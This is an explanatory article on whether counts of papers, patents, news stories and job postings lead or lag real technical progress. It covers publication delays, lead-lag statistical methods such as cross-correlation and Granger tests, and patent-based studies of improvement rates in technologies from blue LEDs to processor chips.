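# Do paper counts, press coverage and job postings lead or lag real technical progress?

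## What are attention signals, and what could they be signals of?

An attention signal measures how much people write about, search for or hire for a technology. Examples include counts of scientific papers, patents, keywords, news stories and job advertisements. These counts are easy to collect and often go back decades, while good measurements of what a technology can do are scarcer. Governments, forecasters and investors therefore use them to judge which technologies are about to become important. The field of bibliometrics uses statistics to study publications, citations and the words in them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024.

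If AI papers or headlines double, whether to expect a jump in what AI can do depends on why they doubled. The same rise in papers could come from universities hiring more AI researchers, whose results are still to come, or from researchers new to AI writing about a chatbot that a company released last year.

### Four families of signal

**Papers and patents** are the oldest family of attention signals. According to Stanford HAI, universities wrote 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, government institutions wrote 12.4%, and companies wrote 11.5%. Academics have a strong reason to publish because jobs and grants depend on it. Companies gain less from publishing and may prefer to keep useful methods secret. So a count of AI papers mostly measures what universities are doing, even though companies account for a growing share of notable new models.

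Applicants file for patents to get a legal right to stop others from using an invention. Patent offices worldwide granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, and 74.2% of the 2024 total were Chinese. Patent standards differ between countries, so a policy change in one large country could move the world total without any change in the technology.

**Keywords** are the words and phrases that authors use in titles and abstracts and that internet users type into search engines. Analysts count them, often with software. The AI Index bases its topic figures on a classifier that labels papers based on their titles and abstracts, using a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. Keyword counts can show a new subject emerging while the total number of papers hardly changes. They also reflect fashion, because an author can describe old work in a newly popular term.

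**Press coverage** comes from journalists and editors who want readers, with help from companies and universities that send out press releases to get publicity. The number of stories about a technology depends on how newsworthy it seems and on what else is happening that week.

**Job postings** come from employers with vacancies to fill. Stanford HAI reports that 2.6% of US postings in 2025 asked for AI skills, based on a commercial database of advertisements run by Lightcast. Lightcast's web page introducing the figures, *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), treats new AI skills in advertisements as a sign that organizations have moved past experimenting and are investing in earnest. Lightcast sells labor market data, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation. An advertisement records what an employer hopes to do, and some employers probably mention AI because it sounds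 modern.

### Inputs, outputs and echoes

Any of these counts can play one of three roles, and the role largely settles whether the count could give early warning.

A count is an *input* measure when it tracks effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Effort comes before its results, so an input measure could lead technical progress. Job postings for research scientists are probably the clearest example, since the people hired have not yet done the work. Even these postings may not lead progress, because the research may fail or the new hires may work on problems that have little effect on performance.

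A count is an *output* measure when it tracks results that researchers already have. A paper describes a finished experiment, and a patent application describes an invention already worked out, so counts of them must lag the results by as long as publication takes.

A count is an *echo* when it tracks reactions to a result that is already public. Examples are counts of news stories about a product launch, papers in which outside scientists test a model already on sale, and job postings for staff who can use it. Echoes must lag too, and one popular release can prompt thousands of papers, so the steepest rises in a raw count may be the least useful for prediction.

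Real counts mix inputs and outputs. A single paper is an output of one project and, if others build on it, an input to the next. Papers also don't necessarily come before products. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development, divides research into basic research, applied research and experimental development, but cautions that one does not necessarily lead to the next. Development work can inform basic research, and basic research can lead directly to new products.

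Attention that follows one advance can also contribute to a later one. For example, press coverage of an advance may attract students and money, which may help produce another advance some years later. The coverage then lags the first advance and leads the second, so saying that it leads or lags means little without naming the advance.

### From experiment to advertisement

The quickest way to publish a new result is a preprint, a manuscript that researchers post on a public server such as arXiv before other scientists have reviewed it. Posting takes a day or so, but authors often wait. Much AI research first appears at conferences with fixed deadlines. For the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors had posted over 25% of submissions on arXiv before the deadline and over 50% before they received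 their reviews. Major AI conferences generally accept 25% to 35% of submissions, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), and many authors whose papers are rejected try again at a later conference, which adds months.

Journals are slower. *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals across the sciences and humanities. The average time from submission to publication was nine months in chemistry and eighteen months in business and economics. Shorter figures usually cover only part of this period. For example, Physics Today's *How long does it take to publish a research paper* reports Daniel Himmelstein's analysis of the biomedical database PubMed, which found a median of roughly 100 days, but this excludes the time between acceptance and publication.

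These figures all exclude the time before submission, which can be the longest part. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It measures the time from the developer's release of the model to publication.

| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Model release to preprint | 218 days |
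| Model release to a journal's receipt of the manuscript | 299 days |
| Journal's receipt of the manuscript to publication | 137 days |

The preprints and the journal articles are different papers, so the rows do not show one manuscript's progress. Still, for about three quarters of the journal articles with usable dates, more time passed before the journal received the manuscript than after. Gabashvili cautions that the time before receipt includes any delay before the authors started using the model, as well as possible rejections by other journals. These papers are mostly echoes in the sense above, and a lab reporting its own new method could move much faster.

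By law, the USPTO, the United States patent office, publishes patent applications eighteen months after their earliest filing date. Grants come later because applicants wait an average of 22 months just for the office's first substantive response, according to *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), a note by the law firm Miller Johnson. A count of granted US patents therefore mostly reflects inventions at least two years old.

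Databases also add a delay. The 2026 AI Index has paper and patent counts only up to 2024. Databases can also count a study more than once, since it may appear as a preprint, then at a conference, then in a journal. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports that, of the computer science preprints that are formally published, nearly half appear in journals and about a third at conferences. Unless the analyst merges the versions, one experiment can raise the count in two different years.

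A journalist can write about a preprint the day it appears, and a company can announce a product without publishing a paper. Press coverage of a commercial AI model may therefore come out more than a year before the journal articles that test it, but still after the work that produced the model.

Job postings can come before or after a technical advance. An employer who wants to use a new method has to hear about it, decide it is worth having and find the budget, which probably takes months. A laboratory that wants to invent the next method advertises before it runs the experiment. A total that mixes the two kinds of posting will be hard to interpret.

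### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A lead or lag here is relative to capability change, meaning a measured improvement in what a technology can do, as opposed to what people say about it. For established technologies, the usual yardstick is cost or performance per unit. For example, on graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, a calculation that cost a dollar in 2006 cost about a fifth of a cent in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in the Stanford HAI report. The unit stays the same from year to year, and the price does not depend on how many people write about the chips.

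For AI, the nearest equivalent is the score on a test that keeps the same questions and marking for each new model. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 85, that is a capability change, dated to the successor's release. Analysts often follow the best score among frontier models, the most capable models at the time.

Test scores are a worse measure of progress than prices, because they cannot rise above 100% and a model may have met the questions during training. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) concludes that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly, while the ability to measure them is advancing more slowly. So when an attention signal and a test score don't move together, the cause may be a flaw in the test.

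Adoption is a different quantity, the number of people or organizations that use the technology. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI, which produces text and images, reached about 53% adoption within three years of its first mass-market product, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The same report includes a figure of 28.3% for the United States in late 2025, from another source, so adoption is not easy to measure either. Economic effect is also separate, and covers changes in output, productivity or employment. Researchers have measured productivity gains in narrow tasks such as customer support, but Stanford HAI calls the evidence for whole economies early and mixed.

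It is important to distinguish invention from adoption because a signal can lag the first and still lead the second. For example, a bank might advertise for engineers to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The advertisement lags the capability because the models that make agents possible already exist, but it leads adoption because the bank's own agents will go into use only after it has hired the engineers. The advertisement might help an investor predict software sales, but it would come too late to warn a regulator about a dangerous new capability.

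### Leading and lagging indicators

The vocabulary of leads and lags comes from economists who study recessions, and much of it goes back to work by Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns in the 1930s. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, from the business research group that publishes the main US indexes, sorts economic series by when they turn. A leading indicator, such as housing permits, tends to change direction before the economy does. A coincident indicator, such as employment, moves with it. A lagging indicator, such as the average duration of unemployment, changes afterwards. A measure counts as leading only if it moves early reliably, not just once.

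Lead time is the interval between a signal and the change that follows it. It varies even for well-studied indicators. The US leading index, for example, has turned down eight to twenty months before recessions and up one to ten months before recoveries. Analysts estimate lead time by shifting one series in time against another until the two match best, a method called lead-lag analysis.

Economists also agree on what the leading index should forecast. In The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?*, the target is the index of coincident indicators. For attention signals, the target has to be capability change, and AI has no single accepted series that measures it.

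The Conference Board puts candidate indicators through six tests, and says that no single series passes all of them perfectly. Two of the tests are hard for attention signals to pass. The data must appear promptly, which rules out even quarterly series, and the standard AI paper and patent counts are annual and arrive more than a year late. The timing must also make economic sense, meaning there must be a reason for the indicator to move first. This is true of a signal that measures an input to technical progress, but not of one that only reflects progress already made.

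A false alarm is a signal that is not followed by the change it was meant to predict. By an old rule of thumb, three straight monthly falls in the leading index mean a recession is coming. Between 1959 and 1999, this rule gave four warnings that The Conference Board classes as false, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. The Conference Board advises against relying on such simple rules.

Such errors do more harm when the response is automatic. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that, once met, sets off a stated action by a regulator or a company. Some AI rules already contain triggers, such as a threshold for the computation used to train a model. A regulator could instead base a trigger on papers, headlines or job postings, but it would help only if these signals led technical progress by more time than the regulator needs to act.

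## How can a lead or a lag be measured?

A claim such as "papers lead progress by two years" compares two sets of dates, one for the attention signal and one for the capability change. Analysts take the dates from first appearances, from the years in which trends turn, or from the fit between two whole series. These methods can give opposite answers about the same subject. Much of the published work compares two kinds of document, such as preprints and journal articles, because documents are easier to date than capabilities. These comparisons help check the methods, since researchers already know which kind comes first for some pairs.

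### Comparing first appearances

To measure a lead or lag between two sources, the analyst finds the earliest date an item appears in each and subtracts one date from the other. If a technique first appears in papers in 2012 and first improves a test score in 2015, the papers lead by three years. One case proves little, so the analyst repeats this for many items and reports the typical gap and how much it varies.

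A lead or lag can be measured best when a single document exists in two places. Preprints that later become journal articles are a well-studied example. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) matched 474,011 of the 744,583 manuscripts that arXiv held in March 2012 to articles in Web of Science, a commercial index of journals. Authors had posted only about 2.7% of the matched manuscripts after the journal published them. The average gap between preprint and article was less than half a year in physics and more than a year in mathematics, and it had shortened since the 1990s. Some of the shortening may be an artefact, because recent preprints counted only if their journal versions came out before the researchers collected their data, which excluded the slowest cases.

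The gap also varies within a field. *Is there any measurable benefit in publishing preprints* (2014), a study of quantitative biology, found that 90% of the preprints linked to one journal appeared within the year before publication, but only 41% of those linked to another did. In computer security, *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) found arXiv versions of 29.2% of the 2024 and 2025 papers from four leading conferences. Among that minority, the median preprint came out five months before the conference paper.

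Conference papers usually come out before journal articles in computer science, because conferences review submissions in a few months. *LeadLag LDA* tests whether software can detect this order from wording alone. It assumes that new ideas spread through new or newly emphasized words, and tracks these words from one outlet to another. A simple version of the method recovered the generally accepted order for the conference papers and journal articles of the Association for Computing Machinery. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* found that most computer science preprints came out before the formal version, and that the share was 16 percentage points higher for journal articles than for conference papers. It attributes the difference to slow journals, which give authors more reason to claim priority early.

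The usual order does not hold everywhere. Among the tests of language models that Gabashvili collected, the newest model in a typical conference paper was 509 days old, compared with 504.5 days in a typical journal article, a difference well within chance. Only 77 of the publications were conference papers, and some of their dates were just the date of the conference. The newest models in preprints were about 109 days younger than those in journal manuscripts, even when the manuscripts were dated by the day the journal received them, after adjusting for the year and how Gabashvili found the paper. People who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models.

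All these leads are months long, and most would hardly show in yearly counts. If authors post evenly through the year, a five-month gap puts the preprint and the published version in different calendar years for only about 42% of papers. The leads also reflect only how results get published, so a preprint gives earlier news of a result without forecasting the next one.

First appearances are less reliable for ideas than for documents, because a single stray paper can set the date and the same word can have several meanings. For example, a search for the first paper on "transformers", the design behind today's language models, would return many papers about electrical transformers. Comparing how often a term appears over time is safer. In *Jointly Dynamic Topic Model for Recognition of Lead-lag Relationship*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared the use of the words "sparse" and "dimensional"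 in leading statistics journals and in Chinese graduate theses, and found that the theses trailed by almost three years.

### Comparing turning points

An analyst can compare the years in which a trend changed pace in two sources. To do this, the analyst plots each source's yearly counts, fits a smooth curve, and marks the year of fastest growth and the year decline begins. The lead is the number of years between the same point on the two curves. A stray early paper barely affects this result, unlike a comparison of first mentions.

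Hu, Dong and colleagues applied this method to astrophysics from 1992 to 2011 in *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications* (2015). They used software to sort 117,913 arXiv preprints and 166,191 journal papers into the same 50 topics, and they removed preprints posted after journal publication. For planetary nebulae, the glowing shells of gas around dying stars, journal papers grew fastest in 1994 and preprints in 1997, so journals led by three years. Journals led in 34 of the 50 topics, arXiv led in 9, and 7 were tied.

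This order is wrong, because matched manuscripts nearly always reach arXiv first. The likely reason is that arXiv began accepting astrophysics papers only in April 1992, and astronomers took years to adopt it. By 2000 arXiv held 63% of journal papers in nuclear and particle physics, according to Larivière and colleagues, but astronomy reached a similar level only in the mid-2000s. So the year in which arXiv papers on nebulae grew fastest partly reflects when nebula specialists took up arXiv. The data also end in 2011, and in three of the seven ties both curves were steepest in that last year, so the real turning points may have come later.

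### Cross-correlation

Cross-correlation, the most common form of lead-lag analysis, uses every year of both series. The analyst first standardizes each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. This puts a count of papers in the thousands on the same scale as a test score. The analyst then shifts one series by a year, multiplies the values that now line up, adds the products, and repeats this for other shifts. The shift with the highest total is the estimated lead or lag.

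If P(y) is the number of papers in year y and C(y) is the measured capability, the calculation is:

zP(y) = (P(y) − average of P) ÷ (standard deviation of P), and likewise zC(y) for C

R(k) = sum over y of zP(y + k) × zC(y)

If R(k) is highest at k = 2, papers lag capability by two years, and if it is highest at k = −2, they lead by two years. Dividing the unshifted total by the number of years gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

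In an invented example, a technology's yearly capability gains over eight years are 0, 0, 1, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, and the yearly growth in papers about it is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 2, 0. The burst of papers has the same shape as the burst of progress but comes two years later. The table gives the correlation at several lags, each calculated only from the years that overlap. It also gives the correlations for running totals of these yearly changes, which are the same as an analyst would get from the levels of capability and papers.

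| Assumed lag of papers | Yearly changes | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| −1 year (papers lead) | −0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0 | −0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1 year | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The correlation between the yearly changes peaks clearly at a lag of two years. The correlation between the running totals also peaks there, but it is quite high at every lag because both totals only ever rise, so a little noise in the data could easily move the peak.

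In a second invented example, one series goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and the other goes 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. Both double every year, so shifting the second by a year only multiplies it by two, which does not change its correlation with the first. The two therefore correlate perfectly at every shift, and their levels cannot show a lead or lag. Growth rates do not help either, because both are 100% every year and correlation is undefined for a series that never varies. A lead or lag can be measured only where growth speeds up or slows down.

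Unrelated series can be highly correlated when both trend over time. The statistician Udny Yule studied this problem in 1926, and *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reworks his example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of about 0.95 with the death rate in England and Wales, because both were falling. *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence* (2022) compared a measure of gender inequality with thousands of random series, including running tallies of heads minus tails in coin flips. More than 77% of the random series correlated significantly with it. AI papers and AI test scores have both mostly risen, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence of any link, and even weaker evidence of which came first.

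### Do grants lead papers?

*Who Leads Whom* (Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, 2010) used cross-correlation to test whether research grants come before or after papers on the same subject. The researchers took abstracts of about 471,000 computer science publications and 17,000 grants from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, from 1991 to 2008. Software sorted the words in both collections into 150 topics and estimated how much of each abstract belonged to each topic. They then averaged these shares by year, standardized the two series for each topic, and looked for the time shift at which the series correlated most strongly. Using shares removes growth in the total number of papers, which would otherwise have made every topic look alike.

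Papers led grants in 49 topics, lagged them in 67, and kept pace with them in 34. In security and cryptography, papers came about two years before grants. In mobile networks and data structures, the two moved together. In neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, grants came about three years before papers. Shi and colleagues suggest this may show that the funder had high confidence in the field.

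The three-year match for neural networks does not show that a rise in grants foretold an advance. Neither the grants nor the publications measure capability, and the topic lost popularity in both over the period, apart from a smaller revival near the end. The match therefore depends at least partly on funders and authors losing interest. The publications also came from an index made up largely of journals, while many computer scientists publish first at conferences, so some work may appear in the data later than it was first published.

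The overall split of 67 to 49 could also be due to chance. If the direction of each lead were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. Shi and colleagues report no significance tests for individual topics, and each series has only eighteen yearly points. When an analyst tries many shifts and keeps the best, some topics will show a lead by luck. However, the estimated lags stayed much the same when the researchers changed the number of topics. The safest conclusion is that the order of grants and papers depends on the topic, so an average lead for a whole field would hide important differences between topics.

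### What a Granger test adds

A series can correlate with another's past just because both change slowly. The economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter test in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-Spectral Methods* (1969). It asks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past already provides. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) describes the standard version, which compares two models. With a memory of two years, they could be written as:

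Restricted: C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + error

Unrestricted: C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + error

If the unrestricted model forecasts capability significantly better than the restricted one, papers "Granger-cause" capability. The analyst should then swap the two series and test the other direction, because each may help predict the other. The test can also include other variables, such as research spending.

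Despite its name, a positive Granger causality test shows only that one series helps to predict another. Suppose a wave of investment produces more papers after one year and better models after three. Papers would then Granger-cause capability, even though preventing the papers might not change the models. Zhu and colleagues point out that neither lagged correlation nor a Granger test can fully identify causes. This may not matter to a forecaster, as long as the relation holds in future, but it matters a great deal to a government that hopes to speed up or slow down a technology by changing how much people publish.

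The test cannot detect an effect that happens within one time step. If a model released in January prompts many papers by June, yearly data cannot show which came first. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), which concerns brain signals, reviews work showing that measuring too rarely can distort the results and even make causality appear where there is none. Yearly series are also often short. The AI Index counts of AI papers from 2013 to 2024 have twelve points, and with a memory of two years, only ten remain for estimating the unrestricted model's five coefficients. Trends can mislead this test as they mislead simple correlation. The Nobel Prize's page on *Clive W.J. Granger* credits him with showing that methods meant for series without a lasting trend can give wholly misleading results on series that have one.

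### Where the data mislead

The most common mistake is to ignore the growth of science as a whole. Almost any topic has more papers now than twenty years ago, so a rise in papers before an advance may only reflect a rise in papers on all topics. Analysts can correct for this by dividing by the total number of papers in the same database, as Shi and colleagues in effect did, or by studying yearly changes. But a topic's share can fall because another topic is booming, even when no one has stopped working on it, and yearly changes are noisier than totals.

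Databases also expand, as the arXiv example showed for astrophysics. In computer science, yearly preprints rose from below 5,000 in 2008 to over 30,000 in 2017, according to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, and some of that growth came from researchers adopting the habit of posting. An analyst's search method can also inflate growth. Gabashvili's collection has 190 publications from 2023 and 732 from 2026, but nearly all of the 2023 publications came from existing reviews and nearly all of the 2026 ones from new searches, so the jump is a poor measure of how much testing of language models went on. One remedy is to count only papers from a fixed list of journals and conferences, as Barbieri and colleagues do with eleven. Even within their list, the count grew from 820 papers in 2019 to 1,991 in 2025, and a fixed list will miss new venues, where a new subject may first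 appear.

Choosing search terms with hindsight introduces a bias that is harder to notice. An analyst today knows that "large language model" became the standard phrase, but someone looking for signals in 2015 could not have known that. A search for the phrase will miss earlier work under other names and make the subject seem to start suddenly. A search for every name that later proved relevant will make the early signals look clearer than they were. Letting software find the topics does not fully solve this. Shi and colleagues fitted their topics to all the years at once, so abstracts from 2008 helped define what counted as a topic in 1992. A fair test of forecasting would use only the documents and terms available at the time.

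Data for recent years are nearly always incomplete. The collection that Barbieri and colleagues released in May 2026 has 397 papers dated 2026, about a fifth of the total for 2025. All 397 come from two survey journals, because the year's conference papers had not yet been added. Without that explanation, a plot of the collection would seem to show a collapse in security research. Missing data can also create a false lag at the end of a series, because the source that takes longer to fill in always seems to be falling behind. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* used data gathered in 2019 but ended its sample at 2017, to give the later preprints time to reach a journal or conference.

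The last mistake is to study only technologies that succeeded. As an invented example, suppose that papers surge in 100 subjects and that 10 of these later produce a major advance. A researcher who starts from the 10 advances will find a surge before every one and may conclude that surges are an excellent predictor. But 90 of the 100 surges were not followed by a major advance. Histories of famous inventions leave out these failures, so measuring how often they happen requires a list of subjects drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

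## Did papers and patents foreshadow progress in earlier technologies?

In 1997 Robert Watts and Alan Porter proposed that forecasters could judge how mature a technology is from where people write about it. They expected a new technology to appear first in journals of basic science, then in engineering publications, then in patents and then in newspapers. Discussion of its social effects in the business and popular press would come last. In what they called the clean case, interest would rise and then fall in the scientific journals, and each later source would repeat the pattern after a delay. If technologies develop this way, a rise in scientific papers gives years of warning before a product.

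The scheme assumes that innovation starts in science and moves in one direction towards the market. Economists call this the linear model of innovation and have criticized it for decades. It remains in use partly because it is simple and the more realistic alternatives are hard to measure.

### Testing the expected order

Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested Watts and Porter's order of stages on biodiesel, blue light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and laser cladding, which uses a laser to coat metal surfaces. They searched titles and headlines up to 2008 for each technology's name and noted the first year it appeared in each type of source. They left out the last stage, social effects, because Watts and Porter gave no count for it.

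| Source | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science journals | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
| Engineering publications | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the expected order. Biodiesel appeared in the news in the same year as in journals and three years before it appeared in patents, and blue LEDs appeared in the news five years before they appeared in patents. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order may hold for technologies that come out of science, as laser cladding did. Biodiesel used conventional techniques, was promoted by farming organizations and was a political topic from early on. Industry wanted blue LEDs long before physicists knew how to make them. To use the scheme, a forecaster would have to decide in advance whether a technology is science-based, but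 Järvenpää and colleagues conclude that the order can be determined only afterwards.

Three cases are a small sample, and their dates are uncertain. The title search found only 11 US patents on laser cladding, while other researchers found 580 by searching more than titles and including European and Japanese databases. A fuller search might find a laser cladding patent from well before 1993, or a blue LED patent that predates the news coverage. News archives also hold much less from earlier years, which makes newspaper coverage appear to start later than it did.

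These dates only compare documents with other documents. The same researchers also give technical milestones for blue LEDs. Crystals of gallium nitride, the key material, improved greatly in 1986, and the first LED of the modern type made from it followed in 1989. Shuji Nakamura's blue LED, usually credited as the invention, came in 1993. Papers with blue LEDs in the title, which date from 1975, therefore led the technical advance by 14 to 18 years. But a reader in 1975 could not have told from a single title whether success would take five years, 14 or fifty.

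Verkruijsse's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How to predict the development of breakthrough technologies* (2010), covers 14 technologies from the materials and pharmaceutical industries, including nylon and the polio vaccine. Verkruijsse divided each technology's history at invention, market introduction and the start of large-scale production, then compared these milestones with yearly counts of scientific papers and news stories. Scientific and market activity grew in parallel, as one would expect of a coincident indicator, which gives no warning. The news counts matched the milestones in only about half of the cases.

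The thesis has limits, which Verkruijsse acknowledges. The sample is small and covers two industries, the search terms were simple, and the counts are very noisy. Two of the three milestones are also commercial, so the results are better evidence about adoption than about capability.

Verkruijsse also reviews earlier research that found two booms in patenting for some technologies. Patent applications rise, peak and fall, then begin a second, higher rise about 15 years after the first began. Scholars link the first boom to enthusiasm about a scientific opportunity and the second to market demand. An investor who took the first boom as a sign of imminent products would have been more than a decade early, and one who gave up when patenting fell would have missed the later growth. Not every technology shows this pattern, so a fall in patents doesn't reliably predict a second boom.

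### Do more patents mean faster improvement?

The order in which documents appear is less important to a forecaster than whether their number says anything about the pace of progress. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, tested this on 28 technologies, ranging from milling machines to wireless communication. For each one they chose a measure of performance that buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential curve to its history:

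q(t) = q₀ × exp(k × (t − t₀))

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.69 ÷ k years. The rates ranged from about 0.03, which doubles performance roughly every 23 years, to 0.65, which doubles it roughly every year.

Benson and Magee then collected the US patents issued in each of the 28 technologies between 1976 and mid-2013, from 154 patents in the smallest set to almost 150,000 in the largest. They calculated several measures from each set and checked how well each measure correlated with the technologies' improvement rates. The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

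| Patent measure | Correlation with improvement rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Average number of citations received | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average age of the patents cited | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |

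The number of patents was a weak guide to how fast a technology improved. The correlation was 0.33, so patent numbers account for about 11% of the variation in improvement rates, and with only 28 technologies even this could be chance. The best single measure was how often other patents cited a technology's patents in their first three years, which reflects both how important an invention is and how quickly others use it. This measure and the average year of publication together account for 64% of the variation. Technologies whose patents cite more recent work also improved faster.

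Patents' citations to scientific literature showed no reliable relationship with the improvement rate. This fits poorly with the life-cycle scheme, in which science drives everything else. However, Benson and Magee note that patent citations may miss much of the influence of science, which also reaches inventors through their education and personal contacts.

*Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2017) describes work from 1990 on CT scanners, which take X-ray images of the body in slices. The economist Manuel Trajtenberg found that citations to the patents tracked the social value of the scanners better than the number of patents did.

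Benson and Magee argue that effort matters so little because inventors in any one technology rely mostly on advances made elsewhere. About 90% of the patents cited by a technology's patents come from outside that technology. In their account, this shared knowledge keeps growing and is equally available to every technology, but some technologies are better able to use it to improve their performance. Designs with few interacting parts may have this advantage, because engineers can improve one part without redesigning the rest. Benson and Magee do not rule out another explanation, that patents are a poor measure of effort.

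The comparison is between technologies, so on its own it cannot show what happens when patenting surges within one of them. Earlier work by Magee and others, cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), found that performance kept growing exponentially even where the number of patents did not. A flat patent count would therefore have been a misleading sign of stagnation in those technologies.

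### What patent centrality adds

A citation count weights every citation equally and ignores what happened next. Patent centrality is meant to improve on this by using the whole citation network, in which each patent is a point and each citation is an arrow from a newer patent to an older one it builds on. Following the arrows traces a path of improvements back through time. A patent is central if it lies on the paths between many pairs of other patents.

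Suppose patents X and Y each build, directly or indirectly, on ten earlier patents. Ten later patents cite Y, but nobody builds on those ten. Only two later patents cite X, but another 50 build on those two. By a simple citation count, Y is five times as important as X. But X connects 52 later patents to ten earlier ones, which makes 520 pairs, while Y makes only 100 pairs.

Raw centrality is hard to compare across time and subjects, because old patents have had longer to collect citations and some industries cite more than others. To correct for this, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared the real citation network with 1,000 randomized versions of it. They made each version by swapping citations between similar patents, so that every patent kept the same number of citations made and received, with the same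 ages. A patent counts as central if it connects more pairs in the real network than in the randomized ones. They then ranked each patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average is about 0.5.

To estimate the improvement rate of a technology, they average the centrality of its patents, or of the patents that these cite, and put the result into an equation of the form:

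estimated k = exp(a + b × average centrality) × exp(s² ÷ 2)

The constants a and b come from a regression on technologies whose improvement rates are already known, and s² is the variance of the regression's errors. The last term is a correction needed because the regression used the logarithm of k. In a test on 30 technologies, the centrality of the cited patents accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates and was the most reliable measure tested. Benson and Magee's two-variable model also reached 64%, by coincidence.

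*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the observed improvement rates next to the patent-based estimates. The figures below are a selection of these, converted into the number of years performance takes to double.

| Technology | Observed doubling time | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
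| Processor chips | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Electronic computation | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Genome sequencing | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Solar panels | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Milling machines | 20.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Hybrid corn | 57.8 years | 14.4 years |

The estimate from patents is within a factor of two of the observed rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. It separates fast technologies from slow ones quite well, unlike patent counts, but it can be badly wrong about a single technology. The miss on genome sequencing is worrying for anyone who wants early warning, because the estimate was less than half the observed rate, and costs began to fall even faster around 2008, when new machines replaced the older method.

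Singh and colleagues mention two explanations of why centrality works but do not separate them, though the two have different implications for forecasting. One is that technologies with central patents improve faster because they draw on advances in many other fields. Centrality would then reflect a cause of progress and could precede it. The other is that a fast-improving technology attracts users in other fields, who then cite its patents. In that case centrality would result from improvement that has already happened.

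Benson and Magee reject the idea that high scores on their patent measures cause faster improvement. They suppose that features of the technology itself cause both. Some later research does treat patent measures as causal. *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen technologies, treats the structure of the citation network as determining improvement rates.

### Can a forecaster compute centrality in time?

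A patent's own centrality means little until other inventors have had time to cite it. Triulzi and colleagues avoided the wait by using the centrality of the older patents that each new one cites, which is known as soon as the new patent is public. Singh and colleagues instead measured each patent's own centrality three years after grant, because it is easier to compute and most of the technologies in their survey were old. Patents also spend years at the patent office before they are granted, so the second method describes inventions that are at least five years old.

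Benson and Magee found that patents available by 2001 gave similar correlations to patents available by 2013, and they take this as promising evidence that their method can forecast about 12 years ahead. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because eight of the 28 performance series had already ended by 2001 and all but two had ended by 2009. The series for passenger aircraft runs from 1926 to 1975, so it stops a year before the patent data begin. The test shows that patents can distinguish fast-improving technologies from slow ones early, which is useful, but for many of the 28 it is not a forecast of later performance.

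A more basic problem is that the method gives each technology one constant rate of improvement, and a lead or lag can't be detected in steady growth. An investor might use centrality to predict that processor chips will improve faster than hybrid corn over the next decade, but couldn't use it to predict a breakthrough in three years. None of these studies tested whether centrality rises before improvement speeds up.

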